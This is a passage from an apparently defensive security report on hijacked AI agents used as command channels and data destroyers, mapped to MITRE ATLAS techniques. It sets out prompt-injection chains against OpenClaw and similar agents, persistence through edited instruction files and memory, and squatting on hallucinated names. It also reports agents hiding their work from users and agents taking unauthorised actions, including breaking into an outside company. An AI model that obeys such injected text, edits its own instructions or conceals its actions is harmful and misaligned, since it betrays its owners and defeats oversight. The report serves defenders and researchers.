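# Compromised AI Agents as Command Channels and Data Destroyers: Threat Patterns and Mitigations in MITRE ATLAS

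## What a compromised agent is and how MITRE ATLAS records attacks on it

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop and connects to tools, so it can take actions as well as answer questions. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as a shell, a browser, an email client or a cloud provider's interface. A compromised agent is one whose behaviour an attacker controls. The attacker can use any access the owner gave the agent, and can make it fetch and carry out commands inside the owner's network or use its tools to delete the owner's data.

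MITRE, a US non-profit that runs federally funded research centres, records both kinds of attack in ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems), a public catalogue of the methods attackers use against AI systems. According to MITRE (2023), the entries are based on real attacks and on realistic demonstrations by security groups and red teams (people who attack a system with its owner's permission to find weak points).

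### Where text becomes action

An office assistant might have two tools, one that reads documents and one that writes to files. A user asks it to read the minutes of Monday's meeting and add the action items to the team's task list. The program around the model first assembles the context, which is all the text the model reads before its next step. Here the context contains the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the two tools, and the user's request. The model outputs a short piece of structured text that names the reading tool and the document. The program recognises this as a tool call, runs the tool and appends the minutes to the context. The model runs again on the longer context and outputs another call, which names the task list and the lines to write. The program runs that call and appends a confirmation, and the model then tells the user that the list is up to date.

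The model only produces text and never accesses files directly. The program parses tool calls from that text and executes them, so the tool call is the natural place for a permission check, an approval prompt or a log entry.

Now suppose the minutes contain a line addressed to the assistant, asking it to make a different change to a different file. The line enters the same context as the user's request, as tool results commonly do according to MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), and the model may act on it. In this attack, called indirect prompt injection, an agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads.

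The language models that agents ordinarily run on can't strictly separate instructions from the material they are meant to work on, because they receives both as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Developers mark off the parts of the context and train models to give the developer's and the user's words more weight than a web page's, but this priority is a learned tendency that no barrier in the software enforces. Databases had a similar problem when web applications pasted users' input straight into database commands. Programmers largely solved it by sending the command and the input separately, so that the database never executes the input. Language models of this kind have no such separation, since every token in the context can influence the output. Training can make injected text work less often, but it can't guarantee that the next rewording will fail.

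People often want an agent to follow instructions in a document ("work through the checklist in this file"). Whether a line in a file counts as an instruction depends on who wrote it and what the user meant, and the agent may not be able to tell from the words alone. Better training might not remove this difficulty.

### How attackers take control

Injected text is the entry route that gets the most attention. MITRE calls the injection direct when the attacker types to the model as a user and indirect when the model takes in the text from another source. Other entries classify the attack by where the text was placed. Text in a database or repository that the agent's tools use as a source of information is AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning. Text on a website the attacker owns may be Drive-by Compromise, and text sent through a public-facing route, such as an email or a support ticket, may be Prompt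 Infiltration via Public-Facing Application. The agent could behave identically in all these cases, but the names help a defender identify which source needs cleaning.

Attackers can sometimes compromise an agent without hiding anything. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, tested an internal assistant that managed a company's code repositories and build pipelines. According to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026), the testers told the assistant it was part of an authorised security test and gave it an access token for a GitHub repository of their own. GitHub was an approved domain, so the assistant copied sensitive internal repositories and pushed them to the testers' account, using only permissions it legitimately held. An assessment of an agent should therefore start with its permissions, which are roughly what an attacker stands to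 gain.

An instruction in a single conversation disappears when the conversation ends, but an attacker can make it last by altering the agent's memory or configuration. This is called persistence, the attacker's continued hold on a system after a restart, a new session or a change of credentials. Many assistants keep notes between sessions, and an attacker can inject a line telling the model to store a "preference" that then returns to the context in every later session. A long or shared thread can have a similar effect. In MITRE's example, one participant's malicious message in a Slack channel can affect how the agent later treats the others. Configuration files can hold the agent's standing instructions, its knowledge sources, the settings of connected tools and the rule that a human must approve risky actions. Changing one of these files has a wider effect, because the change applies to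 every agent that shares the file and outlasts any single agent.

The remaining route is a poisoned tool or package. Agents commonly get their tools from outside, as installable "skills" or through servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. Since July 2026 MITRE has described three places where the poison can sit:

- The tool's description is text that the model reads. A malicious description can change how the agent uses a different, trusted tool, and the agent need not call the poisoned tool at all, because the descriptions of several tools may share one context.
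- The tool's code can do something extra. MITRE's example is an email tool that sends the message as requested and silently adds the attacker as a blind-copy recipient.
- The tool's responses can carry instructions mixed in with genuine results.

In the email example, the model does nothing wrong, so training it to resist prompt injection would not help. A defender who focuses only on making the model resist malicious text will miss this case.

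Malicious packages can also be hard to classify. In February 2026 the malware-scanning service VirusTotal found malicious skills for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that MITRE (2026) has also investigated. Help Net Security reported that the skills posed as legitimate automation packages and carried backdoors and password-stealing software. MITRE advises caution about labelling such packages "tool poisoning". If a package merely delivers ordinary malware and doesn't subvert what the tool claims to do, "malicious package" may describe it better. The label affects where investigators look afterwards, which is the whole machine for a malicious package and the agent's use of the tool for tool poisoning.

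### Command and control, and data destruction

Both harms predate AI. Command and control (C2) is the communication an attacker uses to direct compromised systems and receive results. Conventional malware typically contacts an outside server at intervals, collects an order, runs it and sends back the output. Defenders look for that traffic, so attackers try to make it resemble the network's normal traffic. An agent with a browser and a shell is an appealing channel because it already fetches outside text and runs commands as part of its normal work.

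Data destruction means deleting or corrupting data so that systems and services stop working. Attackers have long done this with purpose-built malware called wipers. With a compromised agent, they need only a tool that can perform what MITRE calls a mutative operation, which changes or deletes something rather than reading it.

### How ATLAS is organised

MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems, and describes the two as complementary. A tactic in ATLAS is an attacker's goal, such as Persistence or Exfiltration. A technique is a method for achieving one, and some techniques divide into sub-techniques. Mitigations are security concepts or classes of technology that can stop a technique from succeeding. Case studies record particular attacks, either on real victims or in exercises by researchers.

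This report cites ATLAS version 2026.07 throughout, whose newest entries are dated 31 July 2026. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) announced a move to monthly releases, so anyone relying on a label should check the current file. They should also check that names match ID numbers, because that version contains at least one mismatch. Its entry on stolen session cookies links to AML.T0103 for cookie theft, but AML.T0103 is Deploy AI Agent and cookie theft is AML.T0113.

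This edition has 16 tactics. Fourteen link to a counterpart in ATT&CK, and the other two, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, cover steps specific to attacking models. Contrary to some secondary summaries, ATLAS has a Command and Control tactic, which MITRE created on 11 April 2024. The count of 15 tactics in MITRE's *Updates* (2025) already includes it, because MITRE added only Lateral Movement after that count, in October 2025. Data destruction belongs with the Impact tactic, which covers attempts to manipulate, interrupt or destroy AI systems and data.

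The correspondence with ATT&CK is weaker at the level of techniques. MITRE lists no ATT&CK counterpart for the ATLAS techniques on using an agent for command and control, destroying data through an agent's tools, or deploying an agent, so a security team that files its alerts by ATT&CK number will have to map these by hand. The division between the two catalogues is also changing, because version 20 of ATT&CK, which MITRE's *Updates* (2026) dates to 13 October 2026, adds AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques.

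Most of the ATLAS material on agents is recent. The September 2025 release added the first large batch of agent techniques, developed with the security company Zenity, and renamed an older entry, LLM Plugin Compromise, as AI Agent Tool Invocation. It also gave each technique a maturity label, which grades the evidence behind it. *Feasible* means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting, *demonstrated* means it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system, and *realized* means an attacker has used it in a real incident. The entries below, from version 2026.07, bear most directly on compromised agents.

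| Technique | Number | Maturity | Entry created |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | AML.T0051.001 | Demonstrated | October 2023 |
| AI Agent Context Poisoning | AML.T0080 | Demonstrated | September 2025 |
| Modify AI Agent Configuration | AML.T0081 | Demonstrated | September 2025 |
| Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation | AML.T0101 | Realized | November 2025 |
| Deploy AI Agent | AML.T0103 | Realized | January 2026 |
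| AI Agent (used for command and control) | AML.T0108 | Demonstrated | January 2026 |
| AI Agent Tool Poisoning | AML.T0110 | Realized | March 2026 |

These labels don't measure how often an attack happens or how much damage it does, and by MITRE's definition a single incident is enough for *Realized*. A broad entry can also cover variants with different labels. Tool poisoning, for example, is *Realized* for altered code but only *Demonstrated* for malicious descriptions and *Feasible* for poisoned responses.

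The labels are also sometimes inconsistent. AI Agent Tool Invocation, the general technique of making an agent call its tools, is *Demonstrated*, while destroying data by tool invocation is *Realized*, even though an attacker can hardly destroy data this way without making the agent call a tool. The label for indirect prompt injection may also be out of date. Help Net Security reported that Mandiant responded in March 2026 to incidents linked to UNC6780, a criminal group whose methods included prompt injection against coding assistants and AI-based security scanners. These tools mostly take in text by reading code, so the injection was probably indirect, though the report doesn't include that detail. *Demonstrated* is safest read as meaning that MITRE has not recorded a real incident under the entry, not that no attacker has used the technique.

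### Hijacked, attacker-deployed and erring agents

A log entry showing that an agent deleted a directory is not enough to establish whether anyone attacked the agent, because at least three kinds of event could have produced that entry.

The agent may have been hijacked. In that case, it belongs to the victim, who installed it for a legitimate purpose and gave it its permissions, and an attacker has taken control of it by one of the routes above. Investigators have to find the text, file or package responsible, then identify which other agents took in the same thing.

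An attacker may instead bring their own agent, a technique MITRE calls Deploy AI Agent. The attacker launches the agent in the victim's environment, writes its standing instructions, connects it to tools, and may turn off every request for human permission. This can happen even to a company that has never adopted an AI agent. The agent's presence also suggests an earlier breach, since the attacker needed some way to start a program there, and removing the agent would leave that way in open. MITRE notes that the attacker gives up some control by letting the agent work out its own steps.

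AML.T0103 covers only agents launched inside the victim's environment, a limit that matters because attackers now commonly use agents. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) quotes CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, as saying that by November 2026 it had responded to numerous incidents involving "agentic offensive frameworks", toolkits that let agents carry out intrusions. Such a framework can run on the attacker's own servers and break in from outside, in which case the victim has no agent to find, hijacked or otherwise.

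The last possibility is that the agent erred without an attacker. In one of Mandiant's cases, an accounting agent got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 API calls in under an hour, which cost about $50,000 and disrupted live business transactions. Errors can also affect outsiders. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar article by the co-founder of the security firm Mitiga, counts roughly 30 disclosures by four AI laboratories between July and October 2026 of agents that took unauthorised actions during training or evaluation. About half reached an outside party, including the model-hosting company Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into in July.

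ATLAS does not cover agents that cause damage by mistake, because MITRE defines its techniques as actions by adversaries. An agent that wipes a database through a misunderstanding causes the same loss that AML.T0101 describes, and many of the same permission limits would have reduced the damage, but no technique number applies. Official guidance may exclude attacks instead. According to the Mitiga co-founder, the incident-response practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA issued for AI developers in October 2026 treat actions caused by prompt injection as *instructed*, and therefore not as part of what the document calls a control incident. If that reading is right, the same deletion falls under different procedures depending on its cause, and responders may have to start containing it before they know the cause.

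## Recognising an agent that carries an attacker's commands

MITRE's entry for using an agent as a command channel is AI Agent (AML.T0108). The attacker changes the behaviour of an agent already on the victim's system, for instance by prompt injection, and uses its tools to fetch and carry out commands. To keep control, the attacker can alter the agent's configuration (AML.T0081) or poison its context, including its memory (AML.T0080). The attacker may also tell the agent not to mention this to the user.

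That description doesn't give a defender specific signs to look for, because an uncompromised agent also fetches web pages and runs commands. D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defensive measures, links attack techniques to the files, processes and network traffic they involve, but in August 2026 its *AI Agent* page had no such links. For now, defenders have to work out the signs from public demonstrations.

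### The OpenClaw exercise

OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer, connects to messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, and can browse the web and run system commands. On 3 February 2026, McCauley, Schulz and colleagues at the security company HiddenLayer showed how to turn it into a command channel in *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw*. They placed an injected instruction in a web page and had a user ask OpenClaw to summarise the page. The instruction imitated the markers that OpenClaw uses to set off the model's own reasoning, which made the model more likely to treat the attacker's words as its own conclusions. OpenClaw then called its shell tool, which downloaded and ran a script from the researchers' server. OpenClaw did not ask the user for approval, and no sandbox limited what the command could do.

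The researchers' script then added a few lines to a file called HEARTBEAT.md, although at that point they could have installed ordinary malware. Each time a chat begins, OpenClaw builds its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads first, from several text files, including this one. By default the agent also carries out the tasks in the file every 30 minutes. The new lines were instructions to visit the researchers' server, look for tasks and do them. When the researchers posted a task there, the agent ran a second script that sent them the user's stored API keys and tokens, which OpenClaw kept in an unencrypted file.

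Every stage from the web page to the stolen keys worked. The attack needed no special trick to keep the user unaware, because OpenClaw never asks before it runs a tool. McCauley and colleagues demonstrated the attack but report no success rate, so a defender can't infer from the exercise how often such a page would succeed. PromptRiskDB's *OpenClaw Command & Control via Prompt Injection*, a third-party copy of the ATLAS case study (AML.CS0051), labels the attack an exercise and breaks it into 18 steps that use 17 techniques.

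The attack persisted because the agent could edit its own instructions. McCauley and colleagues compare this with "write xor execute", a long-standing security rule that a program can't modify the instructions it is running. OpenClaw loads its standing instructions, skills and tools from a folder the agent can write to. The researchers propose putting a barrier around those files that the agent can't bypass and requiring the user to approve every change. They also used a simple injection to alter the assistant's stored memories, which affected every later chat. Editing HEARTBEAT.md fits AML.T0081 because the file works as configuration, and altering the memories fits AML.T0080.

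McCauley and colleagues record no reply from OpenClaw's developers to this exercise, but note that the developers had fixed two ordinary software flaws, one in authentication and one that let an attacker run commands after a single click on a link. The developers treat prompt injection differently. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a report from another team that they closed in May 2026. Their stated policy is that prompt injection does not count as a vulnerability unless it also bypasses a separate control, such as authentication, approval or a sandbox. HiddenLayer's chain might not qualify, because the default settings had no approval step or sandbox to bypass. Anyone running OpenClaw should therefore change the settings themselves rather than count on a patch for this kind of attack.

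### Agent Commander and partial control

In March 2026 Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who has studied prompt-based control since ChatGPT first gained a browsing tool, applied a similar method to three agents. *Agent Commander*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, presents a server that hijacked agents contact for tasks. The operator writes objectives in ordinary language, and each agent decides how to meet them.

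Rehberger hijacked Kimi Claw by having it analyse a document, and NanoClaw by having it visit a website. He hijacked OpenClaw by emailing an agent set up to process new mail automatically, so nobody had to click or ask for anything. For persistence, he used OpenClaw's heartbeat file, HEARTBEAT.md, as HiddenLayer had. NanoClaw has no heartbeat, so the injected text created a scheduled task instead, which a defender who monitors only HEARTBEAT.md would miss.

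In one test, Rehberger asked the hijacked OpenClaw agent to open the user's Outlook inbox, take a screenshot and upload it to his server. The request contained no malware or fixed command string, so a scanner for known malicious code would have had little to match.

Rehberger's control over the agents was unreliable, though. One OpenClaw agent identified the planted lines while condensing its daily notes into a memory file. Another eventually began to ignore the heartbeat instructions, and some agents followed them only in part. Claude Opus 4.6 caught more attacks, but after some testing Rehberger found reliable ways past it. He gives no counts, so it is unclear how often control fails.

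A weak model can also make background jobs easier to attack. Embrace The Red notes that owners often run the heartbeat on a cheaper, weaker model, and recommends running it less often instead if cost is the concern. NanoClaw didn't name a model in its requests by default, so the software fell back to a very old one, which made the attack easy. A defender should check which model each scheduled job uses, because it may differ from the one in the chat window.

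### Traces at each stage and where to break the chain

Six days after HiddenLayer's post, MITRE published an investigation of four OpenClaw cases, including the one HiddenLayer described. Together with Rehberger's tests, the investigation gives defenders something to look for at each stage of an attack.

**Untrusted content enters.** The best evidence is the text that the agent read, so the log should keep that text as well as its address, in case the attacker later changes or removes the page. The user may have seen nothing odd, because some injections, such as those described in Imperva's *Compromise OpenClaw with Prompt Injections in Message Objects*, are invisible to the victim. OpenClaw wraps outside content from certain sources only in markers that tell the model not to trust it, a defence called spotlighting, and HiddenLayer got past it with near-copies of the markers. McCauley and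 colleagues recommend a trained classifier for injected text and a single point through which all traffic to the model passes, which OpenClaw lacked.

An attacker may not need injected text if the agent's control interface is open to the internet. In one of MITRE's cases, a researcher found hundreds of exposed OpenClaw control interfaces and could give the agents commands through the chat window. HiddenLayer counted more than 17,000 reachable OpenClaw gateways, and about a third of the exposed servers ran versions older than the fix for the one-click flaw. An organisation can find this exposure by scanning its addresses from outside its network.

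**The agent's behaviour changes.** A tool call that doesn't fit the user's request is a sign of compromise. For example, a request for a summary gives the agent no reason to download and run a script. A rule that blocks shell commands, or requires approval for them, after the agent has read outside content would have stopped HiddenLayer's attack chain at this point. Such rules are hard to write for OpenClaw because many of its tools are the same shell tool with different arguments. McCauley and colleagues recommend separate functions with narrow inputs, which would also make the log easier to read. Changing the model is a weaker remedy, because The Decoder's *OpenClaw's open-door problem is so bad* reports an attack on OpenClaw that worked across several models, including GPT-5.2.

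The best point to catch the attack is probably after its change has been stored, because the evidence is then on disk and may stay there for weeks. Rehberger recommends integrity monitoring, which compares configuration files and skills with a known good copy and raises an alert when they differ. Scheduled tasks should be monitored too, and so should approval settings, since in MITRE's one-click case the attacker could change the configuration to turn off user confirmation and run commands outside the sandbox.

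Memory is harder to monitor because agents constantly write to it for legitimate reasons. MITRE found that OpenClaw stored text from websites, the user's commands and the output of skills in the same way, with no trust level or expiry date. An investigator therefore can't tell from a suspicious line alone where it came from. MITRE listed six mitigations for context poisoning, including logging and memory hardening (controls on what enters memory and how long it stays). It listed none for altered configuration and marked the question as still under investigation. In the meantime, making the instruction files read-only for the agent's account is a sensible step, provided the agent can't change the permissions back.

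**The agent fetches new instructions.** In the default OpenClaw set-up, a compromised agent would send an outside request every 30 minutes, even at night when nobody is using it. Regular requests to an unfamiliar address are a good reason to read the agent's prompts, though ordinary heartbeat jobs can produce the same pattern. Rehberger expects attackers to switch to infrequent check-ins, which a rule based on timing would miss.

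Egress control, which limits the outside addresses a system may contact, can cut the channel if the attacker uses their own server. It works less well if the commands are on a site the agent needs. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) describes Rehberger's 2024 demonstration against ChatGPT, in which the hijacked assistant collected its commands from GitHub issues, the comment threads attached to software projects. A company whose developers use GitHub can't easily block the site, but it can restrict the agent to named projects.

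**The tools carry out the instructions.** The log shows tool calls that no user requested, and the computer's records show programs that the agent started. Both are easier to spot if the agent has its own machine and account, because the user's activity isn't mixed in with the agent's. Rehberger runs OpenClaw this way, on a dedicated host without administrator rights and with its own inboxes. A sandbox limits the damage further but may not stop the attack from spreading between agents. For example, one agent can read a malicious email inside its sandbox and pass the injected instruction to the main agent in a summary.

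An agent that reads a file of stored keys and then makes an outgoing request, as in HiddenLayer's exercise, should trigger an alert. Storing the keys where the agent can't read them prevents this sequence. Brodt and colleagues also list canary tokens, which are unique fake secrets that trigger an alarm when someone reads or sends them. They rate these as cheap to deploy and maintain, but the alarm comes only after the attacker has reached the data.

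The restriction should apply to all network traffic from the machine, because an attack can get around a block on a single transfer tool. When Spira and colleagues tested ZeroClaw, a related assistant that blocked the usual command for sending data, the attack opened the user's browser and put the stolen text in the web address.

**The agent may not tell the user what it is doing.** OpenClaw can suppress messages for a legitimate reason: most heartbeat checks find nothing worth reporting. Rehberger found that an attacker could use the same feature to hide the agent's work, and that this worked surprisingly well. The defender needs a record that the agent cannot edit, to compare with what the agent told the user. Rehberger recommends logging prompts and the model's reasoning, and keeping an inventory of where agents run. He also recommends a switch that disables agents immediately and credentials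 that the owner can replace quickly, ideally automatically. Restarting the agent won't remove instructions that it loads from a file, so the owner has to find and delete those separately.

### How many known attacks persist

Brodt and colleagues collected 36 demonstrations and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. They call these attacks *promptware*, meaning malware that starts with a prompt and exploits the application's language model. Their kill chain has seven stages:

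1. Initial access: the injected text reaches the model.
2. Privilege escalation: the model does something that its training or instructions forbid.
3. Reconnaissance: the injected prompt makes the model report what it can reach.
4. Persistence: the instructions survive into later sessions.
5. Command and control: the attacker sends new instructions over time.
6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other agents, users or systems.
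7. Actions on objective: the attacker steals data, runs code or causes other harm.

Their main table marks persistence in 17 of the 36 cases, although the counts in one passage of the text add up to 18. In six of the 17, the instructions entered something the application loads every time, such as its long-term memory. In nine, they were in emails, documents or similar sources and returned only when the application retrieved that item. Of the remaining two, one used a code repository and the other a single chat session. An instruction in a document can go unnoticed until someone asks a question that makes the application retrieve it, so a few clean sessions don't prove that it is gone.

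The paper gives three different totals for attacks that passed through four or more stages: at least 21 in the abstract, at least 15 in the introduction, and 22 in the table of totals. The introduction's figure is probably the subtotal for 2025–2026, which is also 15. No attack passed through more than five stages.

Only two cases achieved command and control through prompts alone: the ChatGPT demonstration that used GitHub issues, and Reprompt, which made Microsoft Copilot fetch new prompts from an attacker's server within one session. Reprompt left no lasting change in memory or configuration, so a defender who checks only for stored changes would miss such an attack.

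Brodt and colleagues exclude cases in which the agent runs malware that then takes the attacker's orders. One such case is Rehberger's October 2024 demonstration on Claude Computer Use, an early agent that operated a computer. A web page led the agent to run a malicious program, which then connected to his server. The agent gave the attacker initial access, and ordinary malware detection could have found the program. HiddenLayer's exercise and Agent Commander came after the collection closed, but would count as control through prompts because in both the agent itself kept returning for orders.

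The collection can't show how common these attacks are, because it was built from prominent cases and researchers mostly publish attacks that work. Four-stage attacks rose from none of 3 cases in 2023 to 7 of 12 in 2024 and 15 of 21 in 2025–2026. That may mean attacks are getting more dangerous, but it may also reflect more ambitious researchers and agents with more tools. The cases do show that each stage has worked at least once, which is enough reason to plan for each of them.

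The paper also reviews the available defences and finds three kinds that address command and control but none that address reconnaissance. Every measure it classes as outright prevention made the system noticeably harder to use, so most organisations will have to combine several partial controls.

### How invented names could expose many agents

HiddenLayer and Rehberger used a page, document or email that a particular agent would read. In a July 2026 paper, Spira and colleagues studied how an attacker could use language models' tendency to make up names to reach many agents without knowing who runs them.

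A user may ask a coding assistant to download a software project by its short name alone. The full GitHub address also includes the owner's account, which the model has to supply. If the project is newer than the model's training data, the model often invents an owner. An attacker who has already registered that account can put a project with hidden instructions there, and the assistant downloads it. The same can happen with skills when an assistant drops a word from the name or turns the display title into an unregistered identifier. The researchers call this adversarial hallucination squatting.

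Researchers asked six models for the download command for ten recent projects, 100 times per model and project. The models gave the wrong owner in 92.4% of cases, compared with 0.9% for five old and famous projects. Many wrong answers were useless to an attacker because they named an existing account or a placeholder, but 27% of all answers for the recent projects named an account that anyone could have registered. The rate was higher for skills, with OpenClaw, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, choosing an unregistered name in 127 of 140 trials across 14 skills.

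The researchers then tested whole attacks, in which the agent had to fetch the false resource and also carry out its hidden instructions.

| Agent | Task | Trials per set-up | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, Cursor CLI, Gemini CLI, Copilot Chat | Download a project | 20 | 20–35% |
| Cline | Download a project | 20 | 45% |
| Windsurf | Download a project | 20 | 65% |
| OpenClaw | Install and use a skill | 10 | 40–100% |
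| ZeroClaw, NanoClaw | Install and use a skill | 10 | 100% |

These numbers should be read with caution because all the coding assistants faced the same project, and some acted on the hidden instructions only after the user asked a follow-up question. For skills, the researchers measured the two steps separately and combined the rates because they did not want to publish a malicious skill. The 40% result came from OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 Codex. That model sometimes refused, and it was the only one that fully inspected the skill's scripts before running them.

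Spira and colleagues did not build a botnet, a network of hijacked machines under one attacker's control. They also did not test whether GitHub or ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw skills, would have removed a malicious upload. ClawHub replied that its reviews and scans block malicious releases, but the researchers cite other work that found such scans easy to bypass. The rates also don't measure how many people ask for projects by short name, which would largely determine the size of a real botnet. One of the skill attacks opened a remote shell, an ordinary control channel, so a botnet built that way would use agents to get in and might not need them afterwards.

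The most promising countermeasure is to make the assistant search before it downloads. In tests on Cursor CLI, the assistant found the correct project in 93.4% of runs where it searched first and 0.9% of runs where it did not. It skipped the search in 32% of runs. The tests left searching up to the models, so this was not a controlled comparison, but the gap is too large to dismiss. Search still failed about half the time for one project that shared its name with another. The researchers suggest building the search into the download tool so that the model can't skip it. An organisation can also require full owner and project names or allow downloads only from an approved list.

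Platforms could reserve names that models are likely to invent. ClawHub told the researchers it was considering this, along with stricter checks on similar names. GitHub replied that the report showed no security risk in its service, and Cursor ruled the report ineligible for a reward. Cline said it would consider adding warnings. Until these companies act, organisations that use the agents have to do the checks themselves.

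### Whether criminals use this technique

The evidence that the technique works is strong for OpenClaw but weaker for other products. HiddenLayer and Rehberger each made it work on OpenClaw, and eSecurityPlanet's *OpenClaw or Open Door?* reports that the security company Zenity also set up a persistent command channel there, using the agent's normal features.

All four cases came from security researchers, so the pattern shows what researchers tend to try, and criminals may choose other routes. MITRE's investigation suggests using maturity labels as a rough guide to real-world likelihood, and AML.T0108 is only *Demonstrated*. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026), which announces the investigation, nevertheless refers to "chokepoint" techniques that adversaries rely on.

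No public report since July 2026 appears to confirm a criminal case of AML.T0108, though criminals have used related methods. McCauley and colleagues describe malicious skills on ClawHub containing instructions for OpenClaw to install Atomic Stealer, a program that steals passwords from Apple computers. The UNC6780 group has used prompt injection against coding assistants. In both cases the attackers got in through an agent, but neither account shows them using the agent as a continuing command channel. SesameOp, malware that sent its commands through an AI service, did not hijack an agent.

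One explanation is that criminals have little need to send commands through an agent. An attacker who can make an agent run code can also install ordinary malware, which executes commands more reliably than Rehberger's agents did. Brodt and colleagues found that most attacks that reached code execution went on to use conventional control channels. Another is that victims have missed these attacks. Without logs of an agent's prompts, an investigator might see only a trusted program visiting a website and running a command.

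The first explanation seems more likely for now, but it becomes less likely as companies block unknown programs and give agents access to email and cloud accounts. An attacker who wants what is in those accounts may then find the agent more useful than malware. File monitoring and outbound traffic logs are useful either way, because they can also reveal the ordinary malware that criminals already deliver through agents.

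## Telling a hijacked agent from malware that uses an AI service

A computer that contacts an AI provider every few minutes through the night may be running a hijacked agent, or it may be running ordinary malware that exchanges messages with an attacker through the provider. The two can look alike on the network because both make encrypted connections to a well-known AI service, but they require different clean-up. The owner of a hijacked agent has to find the planted instructions, which a malware scan may miss. If the computer is infected with malware instead, it may have no agent, and resetting any agent it does have would leave the attacker in place.

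MITRE files the malware cases under two separate techniques. In AI Service API (AML.T0096), added in December 2025, the malware calls an AI provider's API. In AI Service Web Interface (AML.T0114), added in June 2026, it sends requests to the assistant through the provider's public chat page. MITRE lists the first as *Realized* and the second as *Demonstrated*.

Attackers have long hidden their commands in services that companies trust, such as Gmail, Dropbox and Notion. The Hacker News (2026) puts the use of AI services for this in the same category, known as "living off trusted sites". Companies often allow AI traffic by default, so malware that uses an AI service does not need to connect to a suspicious server.

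### SesameOp used OpenAI's API as a mailbox

The incident MITRE cites for AML.T0096 is SesameOp, a backdoor that Microsoft described in November 2025. Microsoft's incident-response team had found it that July while investigating an intrusion in which the attackers had kept their access for several months. The attackers had installed web shells, small programs on a server that run whatever commands they receive. They had also altered utilities from Visual Studio, Microsoft's software for developers, to load malicious libraries, and these utilities passed commands to the web shells.

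The team then searched for other Visual Studio utilities that loaded unusual libraries, and SesameOp was among the files it found. The team therefore discovered SesameOp by examining programs on the machines, not by noticing traffic to OpenAI. Microsoft concluded that the attackers wanted long-term access for espionage.

SesameOp communicated through the OpenAI Assistants API. Developers used this service to build custom assistants, and it kept the assistants' settings and messages on OpenAI's servers. The malware needed only the storage:

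1. It used an API key in its own configuration to reach an OpenAI account, where it looked for a storage area labelled with the infected machine's name. If it found none, it created one.
2. It read the list of assistants in the account. Each assistant had a description field, which served as a label meaning "wait", "command ready" or "result ready".
3. If the label meant "wait", the malware fetched a message that set the length of the pause. If a command was ready, it fetched the message, deleted both the message and the assistant from the account, then decrypted the command and ran it.
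4. It encrypted the output, posted it as a new message and created another assistant to mark the result as ready.

The attackers therefore used the API only to store and relay messages. No model interpreted the messages, and the attackers didn't have to deceive an agent. Microsoft notes that the main component had "OpenAIAgent" in its name but used neither OpenAI's agent software nor its models. An investigator who relied on that name might waste time looking for an injected prompt.

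Training a model to refuse harmful requests would not have helped against SesameOp, because the backdoor never sent a request to a model. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Assistants API Exploited in 'SesameOp' Backdoor* quotes OpenAI as saying that it found no evidence that its models were used, and that any web service could be abused in this way. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but Microsoft's analysis of the code supports its account.

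Companies that don't use an AI service can still be exposed to AML.T0096, even though MITRE's definition refers to a service "on the victim's system". SesameOp used its own OpenAI key, so the victim didn't need an account. A company that doesn't use OpenAI may find such malware easier to detect, because any connection to OpenAI would stand out.

### The response to SesameOp

After Microsoft shared its findings, OpenAI disabled the API key and the account that the attackers were believed to have used. The review found that the account had made only a limited number of API calls and hadn't used any models. Disabling a key built into malware cuts off every copy that depends on it, and the attackers can't send a replacement through the same channel. The victim still has to remove the malware and the web shells from its machines.

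PromptRiskDB, whose copy of the ATLAS record lists the case as AML.CS0042, describes the deletions in step 3 as the malware covering its tracks. The account may hold few of the old commands by the time anyone investigates, so a victim should ask the provider early to preserve its logs.

Most of Microsoft's recommendations would apply to almost any intrusion. It advises companies to review firewall and web-server logs often, know which systems are exposed to the internet, and restrict outgoing connections at the firewall and proxy. It also recommends protecting its Defender security software against tampering and setting it to block and remove threats automatically. Microsoft also suggests blocking traffic to command servers, but a list of known malicious servers would not have included OpenAI's.

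The most specific help is a search that Defender customers can run on their own records. It counts connections to OpenAI's API address by program and shows how many devices and days were involved. A company can then check whether each program has a reason to contact OpenAI. This can be hard to judge because many developer tools now have AI features, and SesameOp was hiding in a developer tool. The search covers only OpenAI's address, so a company would have to repeat it for other providers.

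### What the closure of the Assistants API changed

OpenAI closed the Assistants API on 26 August 2026, and its *Assistants migration guide* confirms that the API is no longer available. When OpenAI (2025) announced the date a year ahead, it explained that the newer Responses API now had the same features. It did not present the closure as a response to SesameOp. Microsoft's separate Azure version was due to retire on the same day, according to Collab365's *Azure OpenAI retires Assistants API next week* (2026).

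SesameOp can no longer receive commands in the way Microsoft described. A copy left on a machine is still evidence of a break-in, and whoever finds one should look for other ways the attackers could get in.

The closure did not end the technique. Conversations, OpenAI's replacement for the old message threads, also stores messages on OpenAI's servers. The replacement for assistants is harder to misuse in the same way, because developers can create it only in OpenAI's dashboard, whereas SesameOp created assistants automatically. An attacker would have to redesign the signalling, but the basic method needs only a place where a program can leave text and collect it later, which many services offer, including ones unrelated to AI.

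The old interface no longer works, so a program that keeps calling it is either out of date or worth investigating. But the old and new interfaces share a web address, so only a company that decrypts and inspects its outgoing traffic would see which one a program is calling.

### A public chat page can relay commands without an account

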